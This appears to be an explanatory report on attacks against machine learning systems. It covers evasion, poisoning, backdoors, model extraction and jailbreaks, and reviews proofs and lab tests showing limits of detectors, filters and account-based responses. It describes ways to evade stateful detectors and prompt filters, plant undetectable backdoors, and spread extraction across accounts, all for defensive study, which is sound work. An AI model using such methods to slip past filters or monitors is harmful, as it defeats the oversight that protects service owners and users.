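# Attacks on machine learning systems: the limits of automated detection and response, and the role of human responders

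## Attacks on machine learning systems and the ways to detect and stop them

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, face recognition systems and chatbots all work this way. An attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make the model err, to copy it, or to get something from it that its owner has forbidden. To the owner, many of these attacks look like ordinary use, such as uploading a picture, asking a question or marking an email as "not spam". A defence that acts automatically on such signals can miss the attack or act against the wrong person. Companies therefore also rely on human responders, who investigate suspected attacks and decide how to stop them, often with security measures much older than machine learning.

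Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks on the training stage, when the model learns from data, from attacks on the deployment stage, when people send inputs to the finished model. It leaves out ordinary break-ins to the computers that run the model, because older security taxonomies already cover them.

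### Five kinds of attack and the traces they leave

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output for it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. For instance, researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs so that a model classifies them as different signs, though people still recognize them correctly.

How much a defender can see depends on how the attacker found the change to the input. An attacker who knows nothing about the model except its answers can send it one variant after another until one works. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries. These queries leave a run of similar requests in the logs, which a stateful detector may be able to detect because it keeps a record of earlier requests and looks for patterns across them. But the attacker can also train a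 substitute model, work out the change on it, and use the result against the target. Some versions of this method never query the target before the attack, so the defender gets only a single input. If that input is a sticker on a road sign, no account or network address comes with it.

Poisoning means corrupting the data or feedback from which a model learns. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how spammers reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let it through, and counts at least four large malicious attempts of this sort between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts leave evidence in the training data and in the records of the accounts that sent the reports. Crude poisoning, which makes the model worse at everything, usually lowers its measured accuracy, but poisoning aimed at a few chosen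 cases can leave accuracy almost unchanged. When a developer gathers training data from the open web, an attacker may be able to buy an expired domain on the list of sources and change what it serves, which leaves the developer with no user account to investigate.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Researchers have built one into face recognition systems that work normally until somebody wears sunglasses, which act as the trigger. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by supplying a finished model that already contains it. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because, as Joysula Rao of IBM explained in the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), the model performs well on standard samples and goes wrong only on the trigger. A defender who holds the training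 data can search it, but one who downloaded the model may have only its numerical parameters to inspect. Retraining may not remove the backdoor either, since Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that survived both a customer's further training and extra safety training.

Model extraction is copying a model's abilities by querying it and learning from its answers. For example, someone might send a spam filter thousands of messages, record each verdict, and train their own filter on the results. The NIST glossary defines the term more narrowly, as extracting details of a model's architecture or parameters. Training another model on a stronger model's outputs without permission is called adversarial distillation. Each request may look ordinary on its own, so defenders detect the copying, if at all, from the volume and pattern of requests, together with account and network records. An attacker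 can weaken even this evidence by using a proxy network, a service that passes traffic through many other addresses or accounts to hide its origin.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer has forbidden, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules. The evidence is often visible in the text of the request or the answer. It can also be spread across a whole conversation, because some jailbreaks use a series of messages that each look harmless. The developer can look for this evidence if it runs the model on its own machines. If it has published the model for download, the conversation takes place on the attacker's computer and the developer sees none of it.

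The table below pairs each attack with responses that could apply to it. Whether they work is a separate matter.

| Attack | Where it leaves a trace | Possible automated response | Conventional measure that could still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by repeated queries | Sequence of similar requests; account and network records | Slow or refuse requests; withhold confidence scores | Account ban, key revocation or IP block while the search is still going on |
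| Evasion prepared offline | At most one input | Refuse the input, if a detector flags it; retrain on similar examples | Account ban against a repeat, where an account exists; an IP block comes too late for the first use |
| Poisoning | Training data; records of accounts that supplied it | Discard suspect data and retrain; roll back | Account ban against further poison; takedown of a website that serves it |
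| Backdoor | Training data, if the defender has it; otherwise perhaps nowhere until the trigger appears | Refuse inputs with a known trigger; retrain; roll back to a clean model | Takedown of the infected model at its download site; revocation of a supplier's access |
| Model extraction | Pattern across many requests; account and network records | Slow, ban, or alter the output | Account ban, key revocation, IP block, court order |
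| Jailbreak | Text of one request or conversation; the model's answer | Refuse; end the conversation; ban | Account ban, key revocation |

### Noticing, deciding, stopping

Detection is only the first of three steps in stopping an attack, though writers on security often treat it as sufficient. In the Gmail case, a detector, meaning any automated test that flags an input, a request or an account as part of an attack, registers a surge of "not spam" reports. A person or a rule then has to classify the surge as a spammers' campaign or as honest complaints from people whose newsletters the filter has been throwing away. It makes sense to discard the reports, close the accounts or restore last week's filter only after that decision. A company can detect the surge but misjudge its cause, or judge it correctly but have no means to respond.

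NIST's draft profile for the cybersecurity of AI, summarised in Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, lists Detect and Respond as two of its six functions. It has no separate function for deciding what has happened, and that step is easy to overlook between detection and response.

Detection fails when nobody records the data that would reveal an attack. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants found that ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss a change in a model's behaviour or instructions an attacker has slipped into its input. Such an attack can come from a properly logged-in user over a normal connection.

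Deciding is harder to automate. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) that passed the pages it was unsure about to security analysts. Among 4,600 pages the analysts had to sort, researchers identified only 100 adversarial examples, about 2%, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring images. This count doesn't show how much evasion there was in total, because any page that fooled the detector completely would never have reached an analyst.

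An automated response can punish the wrong person even when the detection is correct. Bursztein had seen many cases in which attackers bought fake likes for someone else's legitimate content, either to cover their own tracks or to get an innocent user punished. A rule that penalised the content's owner for those likes would have helped the attacker. He advised against letting user feedback trigger penalties directly, and recommended checking it against other signals first. ExecutiveGov also reported from the workshop that investigators of AI incidents cannot always reproduce an incident to study it, because a system may give different outputs under similar conditions.

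Defenders use automated responses and conventional measures to stop attacks. An automated response is an action that a system takes after an alarm without a person's decision. The system can refuse the request, end the conversation, or ban the account. It can slow the sender down by limiting requests per hour or requiring a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to be hard for machines. It can alter the output, for instance by giving the verdict "spam" without the confidence score that would help someone copy or evade the filter. It can also retrain the model on cleaned data or roll back to an earlier version. Rolling back requires that somebody kept the earlier version and can tell that the new one is worse, so Bursztein recommended running the old and new models on the same traffic before a launch, and setting aside a set of known attacks and normal content that every new model must get right.

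The argument for responding without a person is speed. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. But an instant refusal lets the attacker see immediately which variant failed. Bursztein therefore advised keeping feedback minimal and delaying it as long as possible. That advice is hard to apply to a chatbot, because honest users expect an answer in seconds and an explanation if they don't get one.

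Conventional measures are those not specific to machine learning. IP blocking refuses traffic from a network address or a range of addresses. An account ban shuts out a user. Key revocation cancels the secret code that a customer's software uses to identify itself to the service. In a takedown, a hosting company or domain registrar removes a website or server at someone's request. A court order can compel a person or company to stop, to hand over records or to give up a domain. Some conventional measures are also automated responses, since a program can ban an account or block an address as readily as a person can. An automated ban or block differs only in that no person decided on it.

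These measures matter more because the defences inside the model are weak. Vassilev, quoted in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, said the taxonomy sets out the theoretical barriers to robust AI partly so that organisations see the need for other ways to harden their infrastructure. For jailbreaks and related attacks, the taxonomy proposes logging what users do, banning those who appear malicious and checking identities. It says that limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones can help against model extraction, but that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around these controls. They can do so by buying more accounts, for example. Bursztein held that the widespread limits per address and per account had been a major cause of the black market in addresses and accounts.

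Sometimes a conventional measure can only stop an attack from being repeated. Blocking an address does nothing about an adversarial example that the attacker worked out offline and has already used. Nor does it repair a spam filter trained on false reports, because their effect on the model remains after the accounts that sent them are removed. Someone has to find and remove those reports and retrain the filter, or restore a version from before the attack. Blocking is most useful against attacks that need continued access, such as extraction and evasion by repeated queries.

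### Detection rate and false positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a detector does the noticing. Suppose, with invented figures, that it examines 100 attacks and 10,000 legitimate requests:

| | Attack | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 90 (caught) | 200 (false alarms) |
| Detector does not flag it | 10 (missed) | 9,800 (rightly let through) |

The detection rate, called the true positive rate in the NIST glossary, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so neither gives the share of alarms that are real, which also depends on how rare attacks are.

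A detection rate has to be reported with the false positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has a rate of 100% for both. Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold. A developer who reports a single point on the curve has already chosen a tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms.

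A detection rate also depends on whether it counts requests or accounts. Someone copying a model may send 50,000 requests from one account. A detector that flags ten of them has a very low detection rate per request, but may still have found the account. The rate is also measured on the attacks in the test, and an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and adjusts to it, may do much better than those attacks did. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of researchers in their field publishing defences they had tested against weak attackers, which stronger attacks then broke.

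The evidence on attacks and defences comes in several kinds, which are useful for different questions. A mathematical proof can establish that no detector of a certain sort could succeed, provided its assumptions fit the case. Laboratory tests measure detection and false positive rates for attacks that the researchers chose. Companies' accounts of campaigns against their own models describe what real attackers did, but only the part that the company noticed and was willing to publish. Reports of single attacks can show in detail who noticed what, and when, but not how often such attacks happen. Network measurements can show how much unwanted traffic a block removes, how soon it comes back and how many bystanders lose access. Evidence about responders' daily work comes from surveys and interviews, which depend on people's accounts of their own work, and from exercises, in which an observer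 can watch them work, though the attack is staged.

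## What theory says about the limits of detection

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service receives 10 million requests a day and that 100 of them (1 in 100,000) are hostile. A detector with a detection rate of 99% flags 99 of the hostile requests. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 legitimate ones. Under 1% of the roughly 10,100 daily alarms are real.

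If staff check every alarm at five minutes each, the work takes about 840 hours a day, which is a full working day for 105 people. If a program instead refuses every flagged request, it blocks about 100 legitimate requests for every hostile one.

Most people overestimate how many alarms are real because they think about the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied it to programs that search a computer system's logs for break-ins. He gave the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

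The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of requests that are hostile, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = (p × D) ÷ (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

When p is tiny, raising D hardly helps. In the example, raising it from 99% to 100% adds one real alarm a day. Lowering F helps a great deal, as the table shows for the same service and detection rate.

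| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 1% | 840 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 9% | 92 |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 50% | 17 |

Axelsson arrived at a similar requirement from a much smaller system. He imagined an office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a detection rate of 70% and the same false positive rate, 58% of alarms would be real. He doubted that any detector could reach such a low false positive rate while catching at least half of the intrusions.

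He also thought that an officer who got 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones would soon learn to ignore them all. He mentioned advice long known in the security trade that the time to get around a burglar alarm is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms. He had not measured this effect, and he listed how many false alarms an officer would tolerate as a question for future work.

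The calculation depends heavily on the share of hostile requests, which Axelsson had to guess and a company may not know. If 1 request in 1,000 were hostile instead of 1 in 100,000, about half the alarms in the first example would be real. A defender can also do better than acting on each alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A defender who waits can collect more evidence about the same user, and how much that helps depends on how many requests the user sends.

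### One attack spread over many accounts

Suppose a detector gives each request a suspicion score. Honest requests average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and requests from someone copying the model average d = 0.1. Nobody could pick out one such request, because honest scores vary ten times as much as the difference between the averages. Over n requests, however, the difference adds up to n × d, while the random variation grows only with the square root of n. If the detector divides the sum by √n to keep the variation at 1, the attacker's scaled total averages d × √n, compared with 0 for an honest user.

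Suppose the detector raises an alarm when this total exceeds 4. An honest account then triggers it by chance about once in 30,000 cases. An attacker who sends 16,000 requests could send them all from one account, about 667 from each of 24 accounts, or 4 from each of 4,000 accounts. The figures of 667 and 4 requests per account come from real copying campaigns.

| Requests counted together | Shift (0.1 × √n) | Chance of an alarm |
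|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | under 0.01% |
| 667 | 2.6 | about 8% |
| 16,000 | 12.6 | almost 100% |

With 24 accounts, the defender can expect alarms on about two. Banning those two leaves the attacker with more than 90% of the traffic. With 4,000 accounts, the defender will probably see no alarm at all. But in both cases, if someone can tell that the accounts belong together and adds up their scores, the total is far over the threshold.

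Under these assumptions, improving the detector's judgment of single requests would help far less than linking accounts. Doubling d to 0.2 moves an account with four requests from 0.2 to 0.4, still far below 4. To give that account the same total as the pooled 16,000 requests, the detector would need a d of more than 6, and then a single request would be enough for an alarm.

The most important assumption is independence, meaning that one request's score carries no information about the next. Requests from honest customers often violate it. A translation agency sends translation jobs all day, and if one of them gets a slightly unusual score, the others probably do too. Suppose that the scores of any two honest requests in a pool have a correlation of r. The shift then becomes d × √n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1) × r), which never exceeds d ÷ √r, however many requests the defender adds. With d at 0.1 and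 a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 1. The pooled 16,000 requests would trigger the alarm about once in 700 cases instead of almost always. A defender therefore has to know how groups of honest customers normally behave, and look for features that such groups do not share.

Innocent traffic in the pool also weakens the signal. If the defender groups accounts by network address and the address belongs to a busy proxy network, the pool may contain nine innocent requests for every hostile one. The 16,000 hostile requests are then part of a pool of 160,000, the shift falls from 12.6 to 4, and the chance of an alarm is 50%. An attacker can get the same effect by adding ordinary questions to the campaign, though these cost money. A defender who tries a million ways of grouping accounts should expect about 30 to cross the threshold by chance.

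Stateful detectors, which group similar requests, have the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda and colleagues derived upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of these detectors.

### Detecting an adversarial example

Pooling does not help when the defender sees only one input, such as an image that an attacker has prepared offline. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that flagging such an image is easier than classifying it correctly by at most a factor of two. Many researchers have assumed that flagging is easier because the detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

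In the theorem, the size of an attacker's change to an image is the distance between the original and the changed version. A detector is a model that may refuse to answer. It is robust up to a distance e if it labels the original correctly and, for every changed version within e, either refuses or gives the right label. Tramèr showed how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never refuses and is robust up to e/2.

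The classifier receives an image that an attacker has moved by at most e/2 and runs the detector on it. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within e/2 of the received image until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds, because the original image is within e/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most e/2 + e/2 = e from the original, and the detector never mislabels an image it accepts within that distance, so the classifier's label is correct.

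Engineers use the same argument for codes that protect messages against transmission errors. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many, because the receiver can choose the valid message nearest to the one it received.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because the search takes far too long when the detector is a neural network. Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims others had made for 14 published detectors. He worked out how robust a classifier each claim implied and compared it with the best classifiers then known. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was far more robust than any that had been built. One detector, for example, had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes of up to 2.9 units on a standard set of small photographs. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45 units, but the best existing classifier had only 30%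 accuracy at that level.

Either the inventors of these detectors had made an unreported breakthrough in classification, or their claims were wrong. Tramèr thought it more likely that the claims were wrong, because most of the inventors had tested their detectors against a fixed set of attacks rather than an attacker who adapts to the detector. In one test on handwritten digits, the change an attacker was allowed to make was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit, so the attacker could have turned one digit into another.

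The 12 claims imply nothing remarkable if a slow classifier is much easier to build than a fast one, and Tramèr granted that nobody knows whether it is. He pointed to evidence that classifiers are limited by a shortage of data rather than of computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. He also compared defences with mathematically proven robustness. The best classifier had 39% accuracy at one distance, and the best detector had 37% at twice that distance, which is very close to what one would expect from the theorem.

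The theorem does not rule out detection. A classifier that is robust at distance e/2 can also be turned into a detector that works at distance e, though again a slow one, so progress on either problem would carry over to the other. The theorem covers only attacks whose size behaves like a distance. This excludes stickers on road signs, because the number of pixels in a patch does not behave that way. The theorem also applies only to detectors that judge one input at a time, so it does not cover a detector that notices the thousand trial images an attacker sent beforehand.

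In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that for every classification task a computer can learn efficiently enough, at least one of two things exists. One is an attack that fools all defenders with much less computing power than the attacker, using inputs that look normal to them. The other is a defence that holds against all attackers with much less computing power than the defender. "Much less" means roughly the square root of the stronger party's computing power, so, ignoring constants, a party with a million units of computation can beat every opponent with well under a thousand. For an ordinary task such as face recognition, the proof doesn't show which of the two exists.

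### Backdoors that no test can find

A company that buys a finished model can examine it without the time pressure of a live attack, but may still be unable to detect a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases no practical test can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one.

The attacker in their proof is the firm that trains the model. In their example, a bank hires a firm to build a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The model is as accurate as the bank wants, but the firm keeps a secret key. With this key, the firm can sell customers a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

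One of their constructions works on any model and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The firm hides a check in the model that changes the answer whenever the input carries a valid signature. A bank that can only send applications and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered model and the clean one differ.

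A bank that can read the model's code might notice the check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also describe a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the complete model and its training data. It applies to certain simple training methods that start from random numbers. The firm follows the agreed method on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with others that look random. To detect the difference, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that computer scientists believe no efficient program can solve.

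That belief is an assumption, though much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones. The proof for a fully visible model does not cover large language models, which are trained by other methods. The attacker must also control the training. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a game in which the attacker picks the altered model and the trigger is chosen at random. They found that a defender can detect the trigger efficiently if the model is a small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions), but not in general if the model can be any program of reasonable size.

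An attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a backdoor through the labels of poisoned examples. The model must use those examples to learn the secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers. A defender who has the model and just as many labelled examples can therefore run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor does not work. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, backdoors with simple secret rules worked, and the defender could reconstruct them. With a hard secret rule, both the attacker and the defender did no better than chance.

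The defender in this argument needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and cannot get them just by having the model. Kaneko suggests that they could come from deliberate testing or from investigating an earlier attack. A responder who saves the inputs from one incident may therefore make it possible to find the trigger rule. The result concerns recovering that rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

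### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discussed several ways, each with a weakness. The client could demand a mathematical proof that the firm trained the model as agreed. Such a proof adds a lot of computation to training, must also cover the choice of random numbers, and is hard to arrange when the client is paying for the firm's expertise and not just for its computers. The client could train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor survives that. The client could also add random noise to every input to spoil the trigger, but this works only if the client knows how much the trigger changes an input.

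Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compared removal without detection to washing one's hands, which doesn't require seeing the germs and does no harm if the hands are already clean. Their method adapts an old technique for correcting faulty programs. For example, suppose a program adds numbers but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the technique picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The u cancels out. The program never has to add x and y directly, so an error on that pair does no damage. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it fails at most 45% of the time, and the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly right.

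The same idea can protect a model that is accurate on average but corrupted on inputs the attacker chose. The defender runs the model on random inputs and uses the outputs to work out the answer for the real input. Adding noise to the real input is a weaker defence because the noisy versions all stay close to the original, and the attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without visibly reducing the model's accuracy.

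However, the defender can work out one answer from others only by knowing how the right answers relate to each other. For addition, an exact rule relates them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved their results for tasks where the right answers lie close to a linear formula, a polynomial, or a function that a few simple patterns dominate, such as a shallow decision tree. These assumptions apply only to the task, so the model can be as malicious as the attacker likes. It is far from obvious that face recognition fits any of these descriptions, and the researchers present their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models in future.

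A company that suspects a supplier therefore cannot always clear the model by testing it. It may have to investigate the supplier or replace the model.

### Copying a model with innocent-looking queries

Model extraction takes many queries, so it seems a good target for a detector that analyses them together. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) examines detectors meant to recognise copying from the statistical pattern of a customer's queries. Such a defence should be complete, meaning that honest customers can use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it catches and stops anyone copying the model.

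Karchmer proved that if a decision tree of moderate size could compute the model, any efficient defence of this kind that meets a basic version of completeness must fail to be sound. The proof assumes that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is very hard. The task is to recover a secret row of zeros and ones from many clues. Each clue gives the sum of certain entries as odd or even, and some of the clues are wrong. Without the errors, the row could be found by solving ordinary equations, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with them.

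The idea behind the proof comes from *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which shows how to choose queries so that someone who sees every query and answer still learns nothing about the function under study or the conclusions drawn from it. One intended use was for a laboratory that pays outsiders to run drug-design experiments but does not want them to find out what it is learning. In an extraction attack, the defender is in the outsider's place. If the copier's queries look just like harmless ones, any test strict enough to catch the copier would also stop honest customers.

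This attack reduces d, the term from the suspicion scores, to zero. Adding up requests then does not help detection, because d times the square root of the number of requests is still zero. The copier also chooses all the queries in advance, so delaying the feedback, as Bursztein recommended against spammers, would not affect which queries it chooses.

Decision trees of moderate size are much simpler than a modern language model, so the theorem does not prove that a chatbot's owner cannot detect copying. It also applies only to defences based on the queries themselves. Payment records, network addresses and account-opening dates can still link accounts whose questions look normal.

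### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Many companies place a filter in front of a language model to reject harmful prompts before the model answers them. The filter has to use less compute than the model, or it would double the compute needed for every request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, someone can easily write prompts that produce harmful answers but that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones.

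The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that opening it takes a chosen amount of computation. A powerful model can do that computation, but a fast filter cannot. The result also requires that innocent prompts vary widely, as they do in real use, and that the filter let nearly all of them through, since it could otherwise succeed by rejecting everything.

Checking the answer instead of the prompt does not solve the problem in general. Ball and colleagues proved a separate result for output filters, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. It concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as their example of a business plan for cutting costs that subtly recommends excluding customers with certain characteristics.

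Both proofs show that there is some model for which filtering fails, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct for prompt filters behaves in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often appeared in practice, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed purely theoretical. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it does not establish that the models companies now sell have this weakness. Their broader conclusion, that no filter outside a model can make it safe, holds if it means that no such filter can guarantee safety for every possible model. A filter could still stop most of the harmful prompts that people send.

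The main theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues see little point in such a filter, since its owner could use it in place of the model, and they ask who would check the filter. But a company could run a fast filter on all requests and reserve a check that uses more computation for the few that look doubtful. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss give some theoretical support for doing extra computation after an input arrives. They constructed a task with many valid answers to each question, in which a defender who does this withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with the same resources.

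### Costs for attackers and the judgement of people

All these proofs concern the worst case, in which an attacker knows the best method and uses it. Many attackers don't. The people who evaded the phishing detector described by Vassilev and colleagues did so by cropping and blurring pictures. A detector that a perfect attacker could defeat may still catch less capable attackers, and it can make attacks harder for more capable ones.

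For the model of 16,000 requests, an attacker who wants no more than a 1% chance of an alarm on any account can send at most about 280 requests from each. The attacker therefore needs about 57 accounts, whereas one would be enough without the detector. Whether this deters anyone depends on the price of an account and how quickly the attacker can replace one, neither of which can be derived from a theorem about detection.

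Some defences make an attack require more computation. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes that a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read the model's answer. The more information the defender estimates an account has extracted, the harder the puzzle. Honest customers should hardly notice, and the answers stay accurate. But the estimate is per account, so an attacker with thousands of accounts can keep every puzzle easy unless the defender, here too, knows which accounts belong together.

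None of the proofs shows that people must take over where programs fail. Cryptographers assume that their codes are safe from people with computers as well as from computers alone, so a reviewer who reads the same prompt as the filter has no special ability to find what is hidden in it. A person can do better by getting more information, for instance by calling a customer or asking another company whether it has seen the same network addresses. A program could use much of this information too if someone collected it and worked out what it meant.

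Reviewers also make mistakes, and when attacks are rare, even a low error rate can lead them to act against many legitimate requests. In the first example, they faced about 10,000 false alarms a day. If they wrongly confirmed 1 in 100 of those, they would act against about 100 legitimate requests a day, as many as there were hostile requests.

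## Laboratory tests of attack detectors

### Detectors that judge one input

In a laboratory test, researchers choose both the attacks and the normal inputs, so they can count exactly how many attacks a detector misses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial examples from seven recent papers. Most judged one image at a time. Some used a neural network trained to recognise tampering, some ran statistical tests on the image or on the model's internal values, and some blurred the image or added randomness to the model.

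The test images came from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Carlini and Wagner considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. One doesn't know the detector exists, one knows everything about it, and one knows how it was designed and trained but has no copy of it.

Because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the detectors' inventors had, six of the ten detectors did much worse than the inventors had reported, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. The first stage of one detector had originally caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives, but against the stronger attack it caught 62% of adversarial digits with 37% false positives. Against the attacker with full knowledge, five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple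 images.

Another design trained the model to put adversarial examples in an extra category. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits from an attacker who was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time by changing the images only about 10% more. On photographs, this kind of detector reached a 70% detection rate only with a 40% false positive rate.

The most successful detector randomly switched off parts of the model and checked whether its answer stayed the same. It caught 95% of adversarial photographs from an attacker who didn't know about it, and still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first adapted their attack to it. Their second attempt succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs, it needed changes about five times as large, but these were still too small for people to notice. The detector would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped after the first attempt,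 so a good result against an adaptive attacker depends on how skilled and persistent the testers were.

The detectors relied on the assumption that tampering leaves a recognisable mark. One detector scored how typical an image was of its category, but 80% of the adversarial photographs scored as more typical than the originals. A statistical test that compares whole sets of images could not tell 10,000 adversarial photographs from natural ones, so more evidence doesn't help if the detector measures the wrong thing. These failures are consistent with Tramèr's later proof that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

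Carlini and Wagner concluded that a detector's inventors must show both that it catches known attacks and that an attacker who knows about it cannot evade it. They asked researchers to report the detection rate together with the false positive rate, preferably with the latter at 1%, and to test on more than handwritten digits. Most of the papers they examined had followed none of these recommendations.

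### Detecting the search for an adversarial example

An attacker who has only a model's answers to go on must usually try many slightly different images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for this search. It works in four steps:

1. A small neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, its feature vector. Chen and colleagues trained this network so that a slightly rotated or brightened copy gets nearly the same numbers as the original.
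2. The detector finds the 50 nearest vectors among the same user's earlier queries and calculates their mean distance from the new one.
3. If the mean distance is below a threshold, the detector flags the query.
4. The service cancels the account and deletes its stored queries. It can wait for a random number of further queries first, so that the attacker cannot tell which one raised the alarm.

They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone sent them all in random order. Because the attacker loses an account with each alarm, they measured protection by how many alarms an attack set off before it succeeded.

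Both standard attacks in the test always succeeded eventually. One took 14,720 queries on average and caused 288 alarms, and the other took 325,200 queries and caused 6,377. In both cases, that is about one alarm for every 51 queries. The detector could hardly have been faster, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The number of accounts an attacker loses therefore depends almost entirely on how many queries the attack needs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods usually need under 1,000. If those queries are as similar to one another as the ones in this test, the attacker loses about 20 accounts.

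Chen and colleagues then adapted the attacks to their own detector. The most effective version succeeded in 76% of attempts, with 97 alarms per success. Another caused 82 alarms but succeeded in only 14% of attempts. If the attacker loses as many accounts in a failed attempt as in a successful one, the first version would lose about 130 accounts per success and the second nearly 600. When the detector compared raw pixels instead of feature vectors, the most effective version caused only 12 alarms.

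A false positive rate of 0.1% is high for a system that closes accounts. If it applied independently to each query, an honest user who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of losing their account. The actual risk could be lower, since a short history contains fewer close neighbours. It could also be much higher for someone who uploads many nearly identical photographs in a burst. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a service might need a lower rate, but noted that some earlier work on detecting adversarial examples had accepted about 5%.

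The detector cannot catch images prepared offline, so Chen and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, in which the model is trained on adversarial examples labelled with the right answers. In their main tests, this reduced the success rate of offline attacks from between 59% and 74% to about 15%. It also raised the model's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%, so honest users would get wrong answers almost twice as often.

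### Comparing queries across accounts

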